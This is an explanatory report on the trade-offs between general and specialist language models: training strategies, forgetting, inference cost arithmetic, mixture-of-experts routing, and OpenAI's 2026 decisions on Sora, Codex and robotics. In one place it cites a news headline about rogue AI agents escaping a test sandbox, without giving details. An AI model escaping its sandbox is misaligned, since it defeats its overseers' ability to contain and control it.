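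The owner of a split system also has to store 16 models, although only one runs at a time. At 2.7 billion parameters each, they total about 43 billion, more than six times the size of the 6.7-billion-parameter general model. Keeping only the seven models most relevant to the benchmarks lowered accuracy by between half a point and one point.

This approach also depends on the router, which uses the opening of a text to choose a specialist copy for the rest. A conversation that moved from tax to medicine would stay with the tax specialist. Very short openings also give the router little information. In one test, an opening of 32 tokens was enough to identify the full document 88 per cent of the time, but eight tokens were enough only 48 per cent of the time.

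### Specialising an existing model

Most organisations that want a specialist model can't afford the shared training stage, so they start from a general model that another company released. They then have to decide whether to continue pretraining on one domain or on a broader mixture.

Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, compared specialised and general training using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They filtered a collection of Portuguese web pages to get 8.4 billion tokens each of legal, medical and accounting text. They then trained every model on 58.7 billion tokens, using seven passes through a single domain's text for the specialists and one pass through the unfiltered collection for the general models.

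The specialists outperformed the generalists at every size on Brazilian professional exams in their own domains. Malaquias Junior and colleagues had expected the advantage to fade in larger models, which have room for both general and specialised knowledge. Instead, the legal specialist's compute advantage grew. To reach their respective best scores on the legal exams, the generalist needed 1.6 times as much training compute as the specialist at 1.5 billion parameters and 4.3 times as much at 14 billion.

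The ratio grows partly because the larger specialist stopped improving sooner. The general models peaked after about 54 billion tokens at both sizes, near the end of their data. The 1.5-billion-parameter specialist peaked after 33.6 billion tokens, and the 14-billion-parameter one after 12.6 billion, only one and a half passes through its legal text. Larger models may learn faster from legal text, but this one may also have started to memorise it. Malaquias Junior and colleagues picked each model's best checkpoint (a saved state from partway through training) using the same exams on which they reported results.

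The specialists did worse than the general models on Portuguese exams in other subjects, so the filter had not simply selected better writing. The larger specialists lost less of their general knowledge in English, probably because they reached their best legal scores sooner and so had less time to lose it.

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results. They trained eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text and tested 18 checkpoints of each. They merged each checkpoint with the original model to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

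The models learned to sound like doctors faster than they learned medicine. When another AI model judged their answers, their scores reached 90 per cent of their eventual improvement after a median of 1.7 billion tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions took 3.5 billion to reach the same point. With only six models to compare directly, the difference wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but a separate measure of word choice also settled early, after 1.9 billion tokens. A company that relied on AI judges could stop training too soon and release a model that sounds more knowledgeable than it is.

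Further training sometimes made models worse even at medicine. On 180 German health conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers against doctors' criteria, three of the four Qwen3 models scored lower than the models they started from. Of all eight models, only two scored clearly higher.

Before merging, seven of the eight models had also become worse at mathematics. These are the scores for the Qwen3 models on German versions of school word problems:

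| Model size | Original (%) | After medical training (%) | After merging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.4 | 5.1 | 18.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 34.7 | 32.3 | 47.5 |
| 4 billion | 71.2 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| 8 billion | 78.8 | 72.0 | 76.2 |

The 4-billion-parameter model lost 13 points in mathematics but improved slightly on tests of general knowledge and science. Merging recovered most of the lost points, and Doll and colleagues found no serious loss of general ability in any merged model.

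### Why models forget

A model forgets old abilities when training on a new domain interferes with them and the new data contains nothing that would restore them. Large models have more capacity to learn the new material without overwriting the old.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the effect in 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They used models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, 12 domains, and between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of text from each domain. In some runs they mixed a little of the original pretraining data back in. This formula predicted the loss on general text after fine-tuning, with an average error of about 0.5 per cent:

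L_pt = L_pt0 + A·D_ft^β/((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

- L_pt0 is the loss on general text before fine-tuning.
- D_ft is the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning data. More data means longer training, which takes the model further from where it started.
- N is the number of parameters.
- p is the share of general data in the mixture, and B is how strongly that data protects the model.
- E is a small loss that remains in every case. It comes partly from restarting training with larger steps than those at the end of pretraining.

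The formula treats general data as if it made the model larger. For scientific papers, Bethune and colleagues found B = 544, so 1 per cent of general data has the same effect on forgetting as multiplying the parameters by 1 + 544 × 0.01 = 6.44. With their other values for that domain (A = 1,523, α = 0.74, β = 0.30, E = 0.06) and 30 million tokens of papers, the loss on general text rises by these amounts:

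| Model size | No general data | 1% general data |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Adding 1 per cent of general data prevented most of the damage and had little effect on the loss in the new domain, though training took longer to reach its best point. One run needed only about 600,000 tokens of general text.

The 1 per cent rule may not hold for larger projects. In the main test by Seto and colleagues, each copy trained on nearly 800 times as much specialised text as the largest dataset here. Average loss on general text can hide damage to a particular skill, such as the mathematics that the German medical models lost. Companies often don't publish their pretraining data, as with Qwen, so anyone adapting their models has to use other general text instead.

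How much forgetting matters depends on how people will use the model. In a split system, the legal copy can safely forget chemistry as long as the router never sends it a chemistry question. Forgetting is a bigger risk for a hospital that uses a single model for both patient letters and dose calculations.

### Starting from scratch

A developer with enough data can also skip the general model and train a specialist from scratch. Longpre and colleagues compared this with specialising a general model, using 2-billion-parameter models in eight languages. They trained some models from scratch on one language, and started others from a checkpoint trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages, then continued training them on one language alone.

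The models that started from the checkpoint were better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach this crossover grows as N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the number of tokens needed grows as N^0.65. An 8-billion-parameter model would therefore need roughly 350 to 700 billion tokens before training from scratch became the better choice, which rules out training from scratch for most languages and professional domains.

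The comparison doesn't count the trillion tokens used to train the checkpoint. That is reasonable for a developer who can download a checkpoint for free. A developer who had to train it would need to spread that compute over many specialists. If ten specialists shared the checkpoint, it would add 100 billion tokens to the training total for each.

Longpre and colleagues don't explain why the head start disappears. One possible reason is that too much general training can make a model harder to adapt. *EvoLM* (2025), a study of models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, reports that general pretraining beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter added little to later performance in a specific domain and sometimes reduced it. The trillion-token checkpoint had trained on 500 tokens per parameter. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports that further training helps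 less the longer the original model has trained.

This seems to contradict Seto and colleagues, whose best plan for a 1.3-billion-parameter model included about 260 shared tokens per parameter. The results may differ because of how much the data changes when specialisation begins. According to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), the problem is worst when the new task is unlike the pretraining data. The copies in a split system continue training on a subset of the web pages already used to train the shared model. Most of the languages in the ATLAS comparison, by contrast, made up only 1.4 per cent of the checkpoint's training mixture.

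### Adding specialised data from the start

If a sudden change of data is the problem, a developer can include the specialised text in pretraining instead of saving it for the end. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, tests this with about 300 million tokens each of chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5 per cent from one domain, and then fine-tuned them on the same domain. At 5 per cent, a model went through the specialised text about 33 times before fine-tuning.

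Models trained on the specialised text during both pretraining and fine-tuning had a lower loss in the domain and forgot less general knowledge than models trained on it only during fine-tuning. They reached the same loss in the domain with 1.4 to 1.75 times less pretraining. Repeating a small dataset usually leads a model to memorise it, but mixing it with general text seems to prevent this. Fine-tuning also started closer to its target, so it had to change the models less. Mixing general data into the fine-tuning stage did not give the same benefit as including the specialised text early.

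The benefit was greatest where the domain was least like ordinary web text. On mathematical proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it. Early exposure closed 81 per cent of the gap between the two model sizes in music, but only 23 per cent in chemistry. For very small datasets, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* recommends introducing the specialised text later in pretraining, because repeating it too many times eventually does harm.

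Split training already follows much of this advice, since the shared mixture includes data from each copy's domain from the first step. An organisation that adapts someone else's model can't follow it without paying for its own pretraining. DatologyAI estimates that training the 1-billion-parameter specialist this way costs more at first than fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter model, and that the smaller model's lower running costs make up the difference only after it has processed about a trillion tokens for users.

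## The cost of running general and specialised models

DatologyAI's specialist is one example of a small model that becomes the cheaper choice only after heavy use. This can happen because a developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it. With the earlier approximations for training and running, a model's lifetime compute is

6ND + 2NT

where N and D are the parameters and training tokens, as before, and T is the number of tokens the model processes for users, including the prompts it reads. N appears in both terms, so a smaller model saves compute on every token it ever processes. Extra training data adds only to the first term.

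The Chinchilla formula implies that the best model for Chinchilla's training budget has 40 billion parameters and is trained on about 2.45 trillion tokens. A 20-billion-parameter model would reach the same loss after about 5.2 trillion tokens. Training it would take 7 per cent more compute, but it would then need only half as much per token to run. Its total compute, for training and running, would be lower once it had processed about a trillion tokens for users.

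### When a small specialist pays for itself

Specialising is another way to get by with a smaller model. Suppose a company uses a general model with 70 billion parameters for one kind of work. It could instead take an existing 7-billion-parameter model and train it on 100 billion tokens from that domain, which would cost

6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOPs

Each token would then take 1.4 × 10^10 operations instead of 1.4 × 10^11, a saving of 1.26 × 10^11. The specialist therefore pays for itself after

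(4.2 × 10^21) / (1.26 × 10^11) ≈ 33 billion tokens

or about 33 million requests of 1,000 tokens each. The calculation leaves out the original training of both models, which other companies have already paid for.

It also assumes that the two models do the work equally well, that they use the same number of tokens, and that no better general model appears. The break-even point moves if either of the first two assumptions fails:

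| Situation | Saving per token of the large model's work | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 1.26 × 10^11 | 33 billion tokens |
| The large model has to redo 30% of the specialist's work | 0.84 × 10^11 | 50 billion tokens |
| The specialist needs five times as many tokens | 0.70 × 10^11 | 60 billion tokens |

If the specialist needed ten times as many tokens, perhaps because it reasoned at length before answering, it would never pay for itself. The 30 per cent case also assumes that the company can spot bad answers at no cost.

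The third assumption is the least safe. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. If the compute needed to match the 70-billion-parameter model fell that fast, new general models would be as cheap to run as the specialist in about 11 months. The specialist's saving per token would shrink over those months, so it would have to process about 103 billion tokens in that time to recover its training cost. The compute needed would probably fall more slowly, because some of the fall in cost presumably comes from cheaper chips, which would also make the specialist cheaper to run.

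### How a mixture of experts works

The 70-billion-parameter model in this example uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts stores many parameters but uses only a few of them at a time. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 30 billion parameters and activates about 3 billion. Each of its 48 layers contains 128 experts, which are small networks, and a router. When a token reaches a layer:

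1. The router scores all 128 experts for that token.
2. The layer selects the eight experts with the highest scores and converts their scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. Those eight experts process the token, and the other 120 do nothing.
4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results together.

The next layer has its own router and experts, so each token passes through 384 experts in all. The routers learn along with the rest of the model, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts. In the split models that Seto and colleagues trained, the router instead picks one complete model for a whole text.

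Running the Qwen model takes about 6 × 10^9 operations per token, a tenth of what an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model needs. Some newer models activate an even smaller fraction of their parameters. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026), an article republished by O'Reilly, lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 284 billion parameters with 13 billion active, and Kimi K3 at 2.5 trillion with 104 billion active.

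This weakens the case for small specialists. If the general model in the earlier example activated 13 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, the 7-billion-parameter specialist would save only 1.2 × 10^10 operations per token. It would have to process 350 billion tokens to save as much compute as its training used, more than ten times as many as before.

The inactive parameters still take up memory. At one byte per parameter, a company that hosts DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs chips that can hold 284 gigabytes, compared with 7 gigabytes for the specialist. A large provider can spread the cost of those chips over many customers, but a company with little traffic can't. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends tracking compute per token, active parameters and total parameters separately. Three of the paper's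 designs needed almost the same compute per token but stored from 5.3 billion to 10 billion parameters.

Wan and colleagues also warn that 6ND underestimates training compute, especially for mixtures of experts. The designs in their main search needed 7 to 17 operations per active parameter for each training token, instead of 6. The gap was unusually large because these were small models processing long texts, so relating tokens to each other took up a bigger share of the compute.

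### What the experts specialise in

Two studies of the same Qwen model reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether its "experts" are parts of the network that each handle a different subject, such as law or medicine, as the name suggests.

In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, on a layer's output. Because that output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, they could calculate how much of each feature's activity came from each expert. In layer 30, the largest contributor supplied 51 per cent of a feature's activity on average, although the highest router weight averaged 23 per cent.

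They then used GPT-5.5 to describe the features that each expert dominated and to group the experts. Of the 128 experts in the layer, 28 dealt with computing and 20 with mathematics and reasoning. Individual experts were narrower. About 87 per cent of one expert's features concerned Java development, compared with 2 per cent of features sampled from the other experts. But 36 experts dealt with things that aren't subjects, such as punctuation, languages and names, and one combined algorithms with physical fitness.

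*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight the routers in three models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, gave each expert on exam questions from nine subject areas. In the layers the paper highlights, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received 30 to 70 per cent of the weight across subjects. Common words such as "the" and question words such as "which" tended to go to the committee, while technical terms went to many different experts.

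In one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, switching off the committee of experts in a single layer cut the share of correct answers from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, depending on the layer. Wang and colleagues did not systematically compare this with switching off other experts, so some of the drop may be what would happen after switching off any experts there.

Both studies can be right. Zhuo and colleagues counted features, so a rare feature of Java code counted as much as one that appears in every sentence. Wang and colleagues measured router weight, much of which goes to grammar and other things all texts share. They also measured routing at the last token of each question by default. Multiple-choice questions probably end similarly in every subject, which would exaggerate the overlap.

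Other studies support each side. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) found domain-specific experts in ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters, while *MoE Lens* (2026) reports that a few experts do most of the processing. The extent of specialisation also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that 56 per cent of the experts in a Qwen model preferred either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models.

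*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) suggests that the results are mixed because individual neurons specialise, rather than whole experts. The neurons that matter for a domain are concentrated in a few experts, generally those the routers tend to select for it, but the sets for different domains overlap, so the experts don't divide cleanly by subject. In the same study, keeping one set of neurons that serves several domains and deleting the rest reduced memory and compute, and preserved abilities about as well as deleting whole experts did.

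### Choosing a model for each request

A company can also route whole requests between separate models, so that a cheap model handles the easy ones. OpenAI did this when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. A router sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools and whether the user asked for careful thought. Both models were generalists, and the routing determined how much effort went into each message. The router failed for part of the launch period, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this made GPT-5 seem much less capable.

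If a router sends a share q of the work to a large model and the rest to a small one, the average compute per token is

(1 − q) × small + q × large

With the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models from before and q = 0.2, that comes to 3.9 × 10^10 operations, or 28 per cent of the number needed when always using the large model. Even if the small model used no compute, the total could not fall below 20 per cent, so most of any further reduction would have to come from sending less work to the large model.

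A router that chooses between a small and a large model has to predict which requests the small model will get wrong. In LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, a test by a company that makes routing software, a rule-based score of each prompt's complexity did not predict when the cheapest of three models would give an acceptable answer. The middle model cost 14.1 times as much as the cheapest and did worse, so a perfect router would rarely have used it. *RADAR* (Fernandez, Kveton and colleagues, 2025) treats each combination of model size and reasoning budget as a separate option, so a router can give a small model a larger reasoning budget before turning to a large model.

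In a cascade, the small model tries every request first and the large model takes over if the answer looks unreliable, so there is no need to predict failures in advance. *Inference-Time Distillation*, by Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, uses cascades that check whether repeated answers agree. It also adds relevant worked examples to the prompt, which can improve a cheap model without training.

### Savings from training and savings from prompts

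When a small model matches a large one, the improvement may come from training, better instructions, routing, or some combination. Gibson and Elmalaha's *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* separates the effects of training and prompting on a task at Airbnb. The company needed a model to check user content against its pricing and payment rules thousands of times a minute, with each check taking no more than 200 milliseconds.

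Fine-tuning Gemma4-E2B, an open model with 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of examples raised its F1 score from 0.563 to 0.902. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model either flags innocent content or misses violations.) With the same 400-word prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol scored about 0.88, based on its reported precision and recall. A 2,700-word prompt with worked examples raised the large commercial models' scores by 0.01 to 0.03, so they roughly matched the fine-tuned Gemma model, but small models without fine-tuning remained far behind.

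The specialist was also faster, with a median response time of 35 milliseconds, compared with about 900 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. At Airbnb's volume, those two models cost about a hundred times as much to run as the single rented chip the specialist needed. But that chip costs the same when idle, so the commercial models were cheaper below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute. These figures cover only serving, and a company starting from nothing would also have to collect and label the examples.

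LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can lower the traffic a specialist model needs to justify its running cost. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. Rosenblat explains that a hosting company can load these parameters onto a model that is already serving other customers, so the specialist's owner doesn't have to rent a chip full-time.

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) reports savings on a banking benchmark from tailoring the prompts to each model and, in one set-up, also passing hard cases to a bigger model. This is evidence for better prompts and routing, but it is little evidence on whether a bank should train a specialist model. The 7 per cent figure excludes developers' time, and the method depends on being able to tell successful runs from failed ones.

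*FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and Evanini) describes a banking specialist with 12 billion parameters, trained on 143 million tokens. One pass through that data takes about 10^19 operations. Running the specialist instead of a 70-billion-parameter general model would save that much compute after only about 90 million tokens. For a project of this size, training compute is a minor expense compared with preparing good data.

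Changes to the software around a model can also greatly affect its performance. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, raised the score of GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, from 52.8 to 66.5 without changing the model. A company that compares a carefully configured specialist with a general model on default settings could easily mistake such a gain for a benefit of specialisation.

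Rosenblat's article also describes training a 15-million-parameter chess model from scratch on a Mac mini. The model predicted a human player's next move 27 per cent of the time, which shows how cheaply an individual can train a narrow model. However, Rosenblat did not test a general model on the same task, and predicting human moves is different from playing well. Stockfish, the chess engine that Rosenblat contrasts with chatbots, owes much of its strength to a search algorithm built for chess.

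### Small models in agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, often by calling other software, and many of these steps are narrow and repetitive. In 2025 NVIDIA researchers argued in *Small Language Models Are the Future of Agentic AI* that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters could do much of this work, and would be cheaper and easier to adapt and deploy. Clemson University's article about its work with NVIDIA, *Small Models, Big Capabilities*, describes the company's view that business agents will rely mainly on specialised small models.

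NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument because it publishes open models and sells chips, which companies need to host their own models. But it also sells the chips that run the largest models, so it has a commercial interest on the other side as well.

*AgentFloor*, a benchmark by Karmakar and Chatterjee, provides some independent support. It compared 16 open models of 0.27 to 32 billion parameters with GPT-5 on 30 tasks. According to Clauday's summary of the work, also titled *AgentFloor*, small and medium-sized models were good enough for most short, structured tool-use tasks. GPT-5 kept a clear lead on long tasks that required sustained planning. The models tested were mostly general, so the results support using small models more than they support specialising them.

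Long tasks are harder for small models partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A large model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 82 per cent of tasks, while a small model at 97 per cent completes 54 per cent. If the small model costs a tenth as much per attempt, it still costs less than a sixth as much per completed task. The extra failures matter most when they do harm or nobody notices them, as with a payment sent to the wrong account.

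Most of the evidence for specialised small models also comes from simple work. Gattupalli points out in *Domain-Adapted Hybrid Mamba–Attention SLM for Legal Billing Review* that most of it concerns extracting a single piece of information from a document, and instead tests a 12-billion-parameter specialist on nine kinds of legal-billing task. Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a general model with a good prompt for tasks that are low-volume or change from week to week. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla, cited by Rosenblat, recommends the same for a young company that is still working out what it needs.

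Comparisons of running costs leave out some of the costs of small open models. Evident's *Why cheap AI ain't cheap* points out that large AI companies send engineers to help customers clean up their data and meet security requirements. A bank that switches to an open model has to do more of that work itself.

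## How companies have chosen between breadth and focus

The biggest AI companies sell general models, but they have to decide which products and research projects get their chips. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are the easiest to follow because its executives explained many of them in interviews. Within a year, the company shut down a video generator, concentrated on a programming tool and disbanded its robotics team.

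In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company didn't have enough compute even for its two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that could carry out hard tasks.

### Ending Sora

OpenAI introduced Sora, a video generation model, in early 2024 and released a second version, along with an app, in September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described the work as research as well as entertainment, arguing that AI would need such models to learn how the physical world behaves.

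OpenAI's Sora video app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January 2026 downloads had fallen 45 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). On 24 March OpenAI told staff it would close Sora. The closure also ended an agreement in which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invested $1 billion in the company.

Sora cost about $1 million a day, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by The Decoder, while its users fell from about a million to about 500,000. That is about $2 a day, or $60 a month, for each remaining user, far more than most people pay for an entertainment app.

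But $1 million a day adds up to $365 million a year, only about 4 per cent of the $9 billion that Epoch AI gives as OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025, so closing the app could not have relieved the shortage by itself. OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models, which would have needed their own chips, experiments and engineers.

Brockman explained that Sora sat on "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models. OpenAI built the two very differently, so progress on one might do little for the other. The company kept ChatGPT's image generation, another popular consumer feature, because it uses the GPT architecture, and kept working on speech for the same reason. Compute used for the GPT models can improve text, code, images and speech together, while Sora's compute mostly improved video. Brockman agreed that OpenAI might miss something by focusing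 on one branch.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave another reason in a podcast interview summarised in 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In early 2025 OpenAI was buying huge amounts of compute and worried that its revenue wouldn't keep up. Consumer apps and media were partly a hedge, because they would use the chips if demand for its main products grew slowly. Demand grew much faster than expected, so the video app was taking chips away from more valuable work.

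Altman gave his account after the fact, and it is neater than the one OpenAI gave when it released Sora 2. Both motives may have been real. The research motive outlasted the app for a while, since OpenAI said in March that Sora's research team would keep simulating the physical world to help robots.

### Concentrating on Codex

Much of the compute went to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had told employees to stop spending time on "side quests" and was merging several products into one desktop app.

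OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic, whose programming agent, Claude Code, had become a leading tool for developers. By August Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to Time magazine figures cited in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026).

Those figures come from *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a Time cover story for which OpenAI's leaders gave extensive interviews. iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026) quotes Altman admitting to "missteps" in product direction and saying that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining. *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), 爱范儿's Chinese summary of the Time story, reports that he also said OpenAI had spread itself too thin. Besides Sora, the company cut back Atlas, its separate web browser. In July, its revenue from businesses overtook its revenue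 from consumers for the first time.

Programming also suits reinforcement learning, because a program can run the model's code and check whether it works. Brockman said OpenAI had become very good at training models on tasks it could measure, starting with mathematics and programming problems. Another model can grade more open-ended work against a list of criteria, but grading a poem is much harder than testing a program. Video is similarly hard to grade, although Brockman didn't give that as a reason for dropping Sora.

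OpenAI had also misjudged what customers needed because it relied on automatic checking. Brockman said its models had always had the best results in programming competitions but had no exposure to real companies' codebases, which are much messier. Around mid-2025 OpenAI set up a team to find the gaps and build training data and practice environments closer to real software work, including tasks in which a user interrupts the model partway through. By spring 2026 Brockman thought OpenAI had caught up with its competitors, apart from some weakness in designing user interfaces.

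OpenAI expected work on Codex to improve its other products too. The Codex app consists of a model that can program and a harness, the software through which the model uses tools and receives information. The same harness can work with spreadsheets, documents and email, and one member of OpenAI's communications team used it to sort through feedback. OpenAI had built slightly different harnesses for several products and was replacing them with one. Brockman had come to think that the technology behind Codex was mostly about solving problems in general. OpenAI also expected coding agents to speed up its research.

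In July the Codex desktop app became the new desktop app for ChatGPT, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June. By October, Codex and ChatGPT for Work together had more than 40 million, so comparing the two figures overstates the growth of Codex itself.

OpenAI had already begun to merge its models as well as its apps. For a time it released separate programming models, such as GPT-5.2-Codex, alongside its general ones. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4, which it described as its first main-line reasoning model to include the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex.

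### Sora's possible return and the end of the robotics team

OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model.

Less than three weeks after that date, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that another company might take the model over. According to 杨's *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (2026), OpenAI was in talks with a start-up that wanted to adapt Sora into a professional tool for film-makers. The start-up's founders were the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles, and former Dropbox chief financial officer Sujay Jaswa. OpenAI would receive shares in return, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), but the two sides hadn't settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights (its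 trained parameters).

Such a deal would make sense if the start-up paid for its own chips. Sora could then earn money for OpenAI without competing with Codex for compute. A specialist model that isn't worth running at one company may still be worthwhile for a company with fewer profitable uses for its chips.

OpenAI wound down its first robotics team in 2020. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later said that there was too little robot data and that other methods offered a more efficient path to AGI. Language models could learn from a vast supply of existing text. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026) reports that Altman has compared OpenAI's decision to drop robotics to work on GPT-3 with its decision to drop Sora when programming agents took off.

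Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI rebuilt the team in 2024 and disbanded it again in November 2026. The team's researchers joined the main research group, and the applied robotics and hardware staff joined the product division. OpenAI told Shao that, at the start of the year, its researchers had assumed the best route to capable robots was to build on models such as Sora. They had since found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly.

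Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, read the change as a sign that OpenAI no longer saw robotics as a special problem. Cost may also have played a part, since OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter and was preparing for a possible stock-market listing. But it kept the researchers and still plans to show its own humanoid robot in 2027, so this was a smaller retreat than the one in 2020. OpenAI's explanation could also hold even if a general model doesn't beat the best specialist robot models, as long as it can run a robot well enough to be worth improving.

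### Fewer products and a broader model

All of these decisions, which people sometimes describe as OpenAI "narrowing", reduced the number of separate products, models or teams, but the general model took on more kinds of work.

| Decision | Effect on products | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| Ending Sora | OpenAI closed its video app and API | OpenAI cancelled new specialist video models |
| Merging Codex and ChatGPT | Two desktop apps became one | The general model gained the coding specialist's abilities |
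| Disbanding the robotics team | OpenAI still plans a humanoid robot | Robot control became a job for the general model |

A company could also narrow a model without closing any products, for example by replacing most of its reinforcement-learning tasks with programming tasks. This would be hard for outsiders to detect, because companies rarely publish the mix of data and tasks they train on.

In a September interview reported in 卜's *OpenAI总裁*, Brockman said OpenAI wanted to do the opposite and build one system on one unified set of technology. OpenAI staff had spent part of the year writing "skills", instructions that showed its models the right way to do particular jobs inside the company. Some of these instructions made Astra's results worse, because the model found better methods by itself. If a company had trained a specialist model for each of those jobs, its investment could have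 lost value in the same way.

OpenAI's business focus also has limits. 爱范儿 points out that OpenAI is still investing in chips, data centres, wearable devices, brain–computer interfaces and robots, and doubts that it should take on so much just after blaming its troubles on having too many projects.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic is the usual example of a company that gained by concentrating on programming. iPhone in Canada attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in revenue and valuation largely to Claude Code, and The Decoder describes OpenAI's shift towards programming and business customers as mirroring Anthropic's. But Claude Code runs on a general model that Anthropic also sells for writing, research and analysis. Its commercial success is therefore much better evidence for choosing a profitable market than for training a narrow model.

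Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* recommends that developers report how they allocate compute, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own measurements. Readers would need a breakdown by subject to tell whether Anthropic's training is as concentrated on code as its reputation suggests.

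Google has kept a wider range of models. It continued with video generation when OpenAI stopped, as The Information notes, and it also develops specialist scientific models such as AlphaFold. When Google introduced Gemini, its main model, in December 2023, it said it had designed the model from the start to work with text, images, audio, video and code. Gemini had more than a billion monthly users by August 2026, according to 爱范儿.

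Google can probably afford this more easily than its rivals. It designs its own AI chips, and its advertising business brings in money whether or not a new model succeeds. Video is also more useful to Google, which owns YouTube, than to a company that sells mainly to programmers. But size isn't the whole explanation, because MiniMax, a far smaller company, put much of its spending on final training runs into a video generator. A small company may do better in a market that the leaders have left than in one where they all compete.

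### Choosing between pretraining and post-training

OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2025, but between stages of training. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI also explains why OpenAI didn't apply the new reinforcement-learning methods to GPT-4.5, or keep post-training the smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5.

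A larger model uses more compute on every attempt at a task, so experiments become slower and more expensive. Reinforcement learning also needs many good tasks, which take time to design. OpenAI had little time, because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI is less sure that OpenAI chose a smaller model to save on running costs, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

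The comparison covers only final training runs, so GPT-5 may not have been a cheaper project overall. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising at the time, and the company may have spent less on the final run but more on the experiments leading up to it.

The choice seems to have hurt OpenAI later. Altman said the company had fallen behind in pretraining research. Brockman argues that the stages of training multiply each other's effects, because a better pretrained model knows more at the start of reinforcement learning, makes fewer mistakes and learns faster. With Astra, OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for a training run for the first time.

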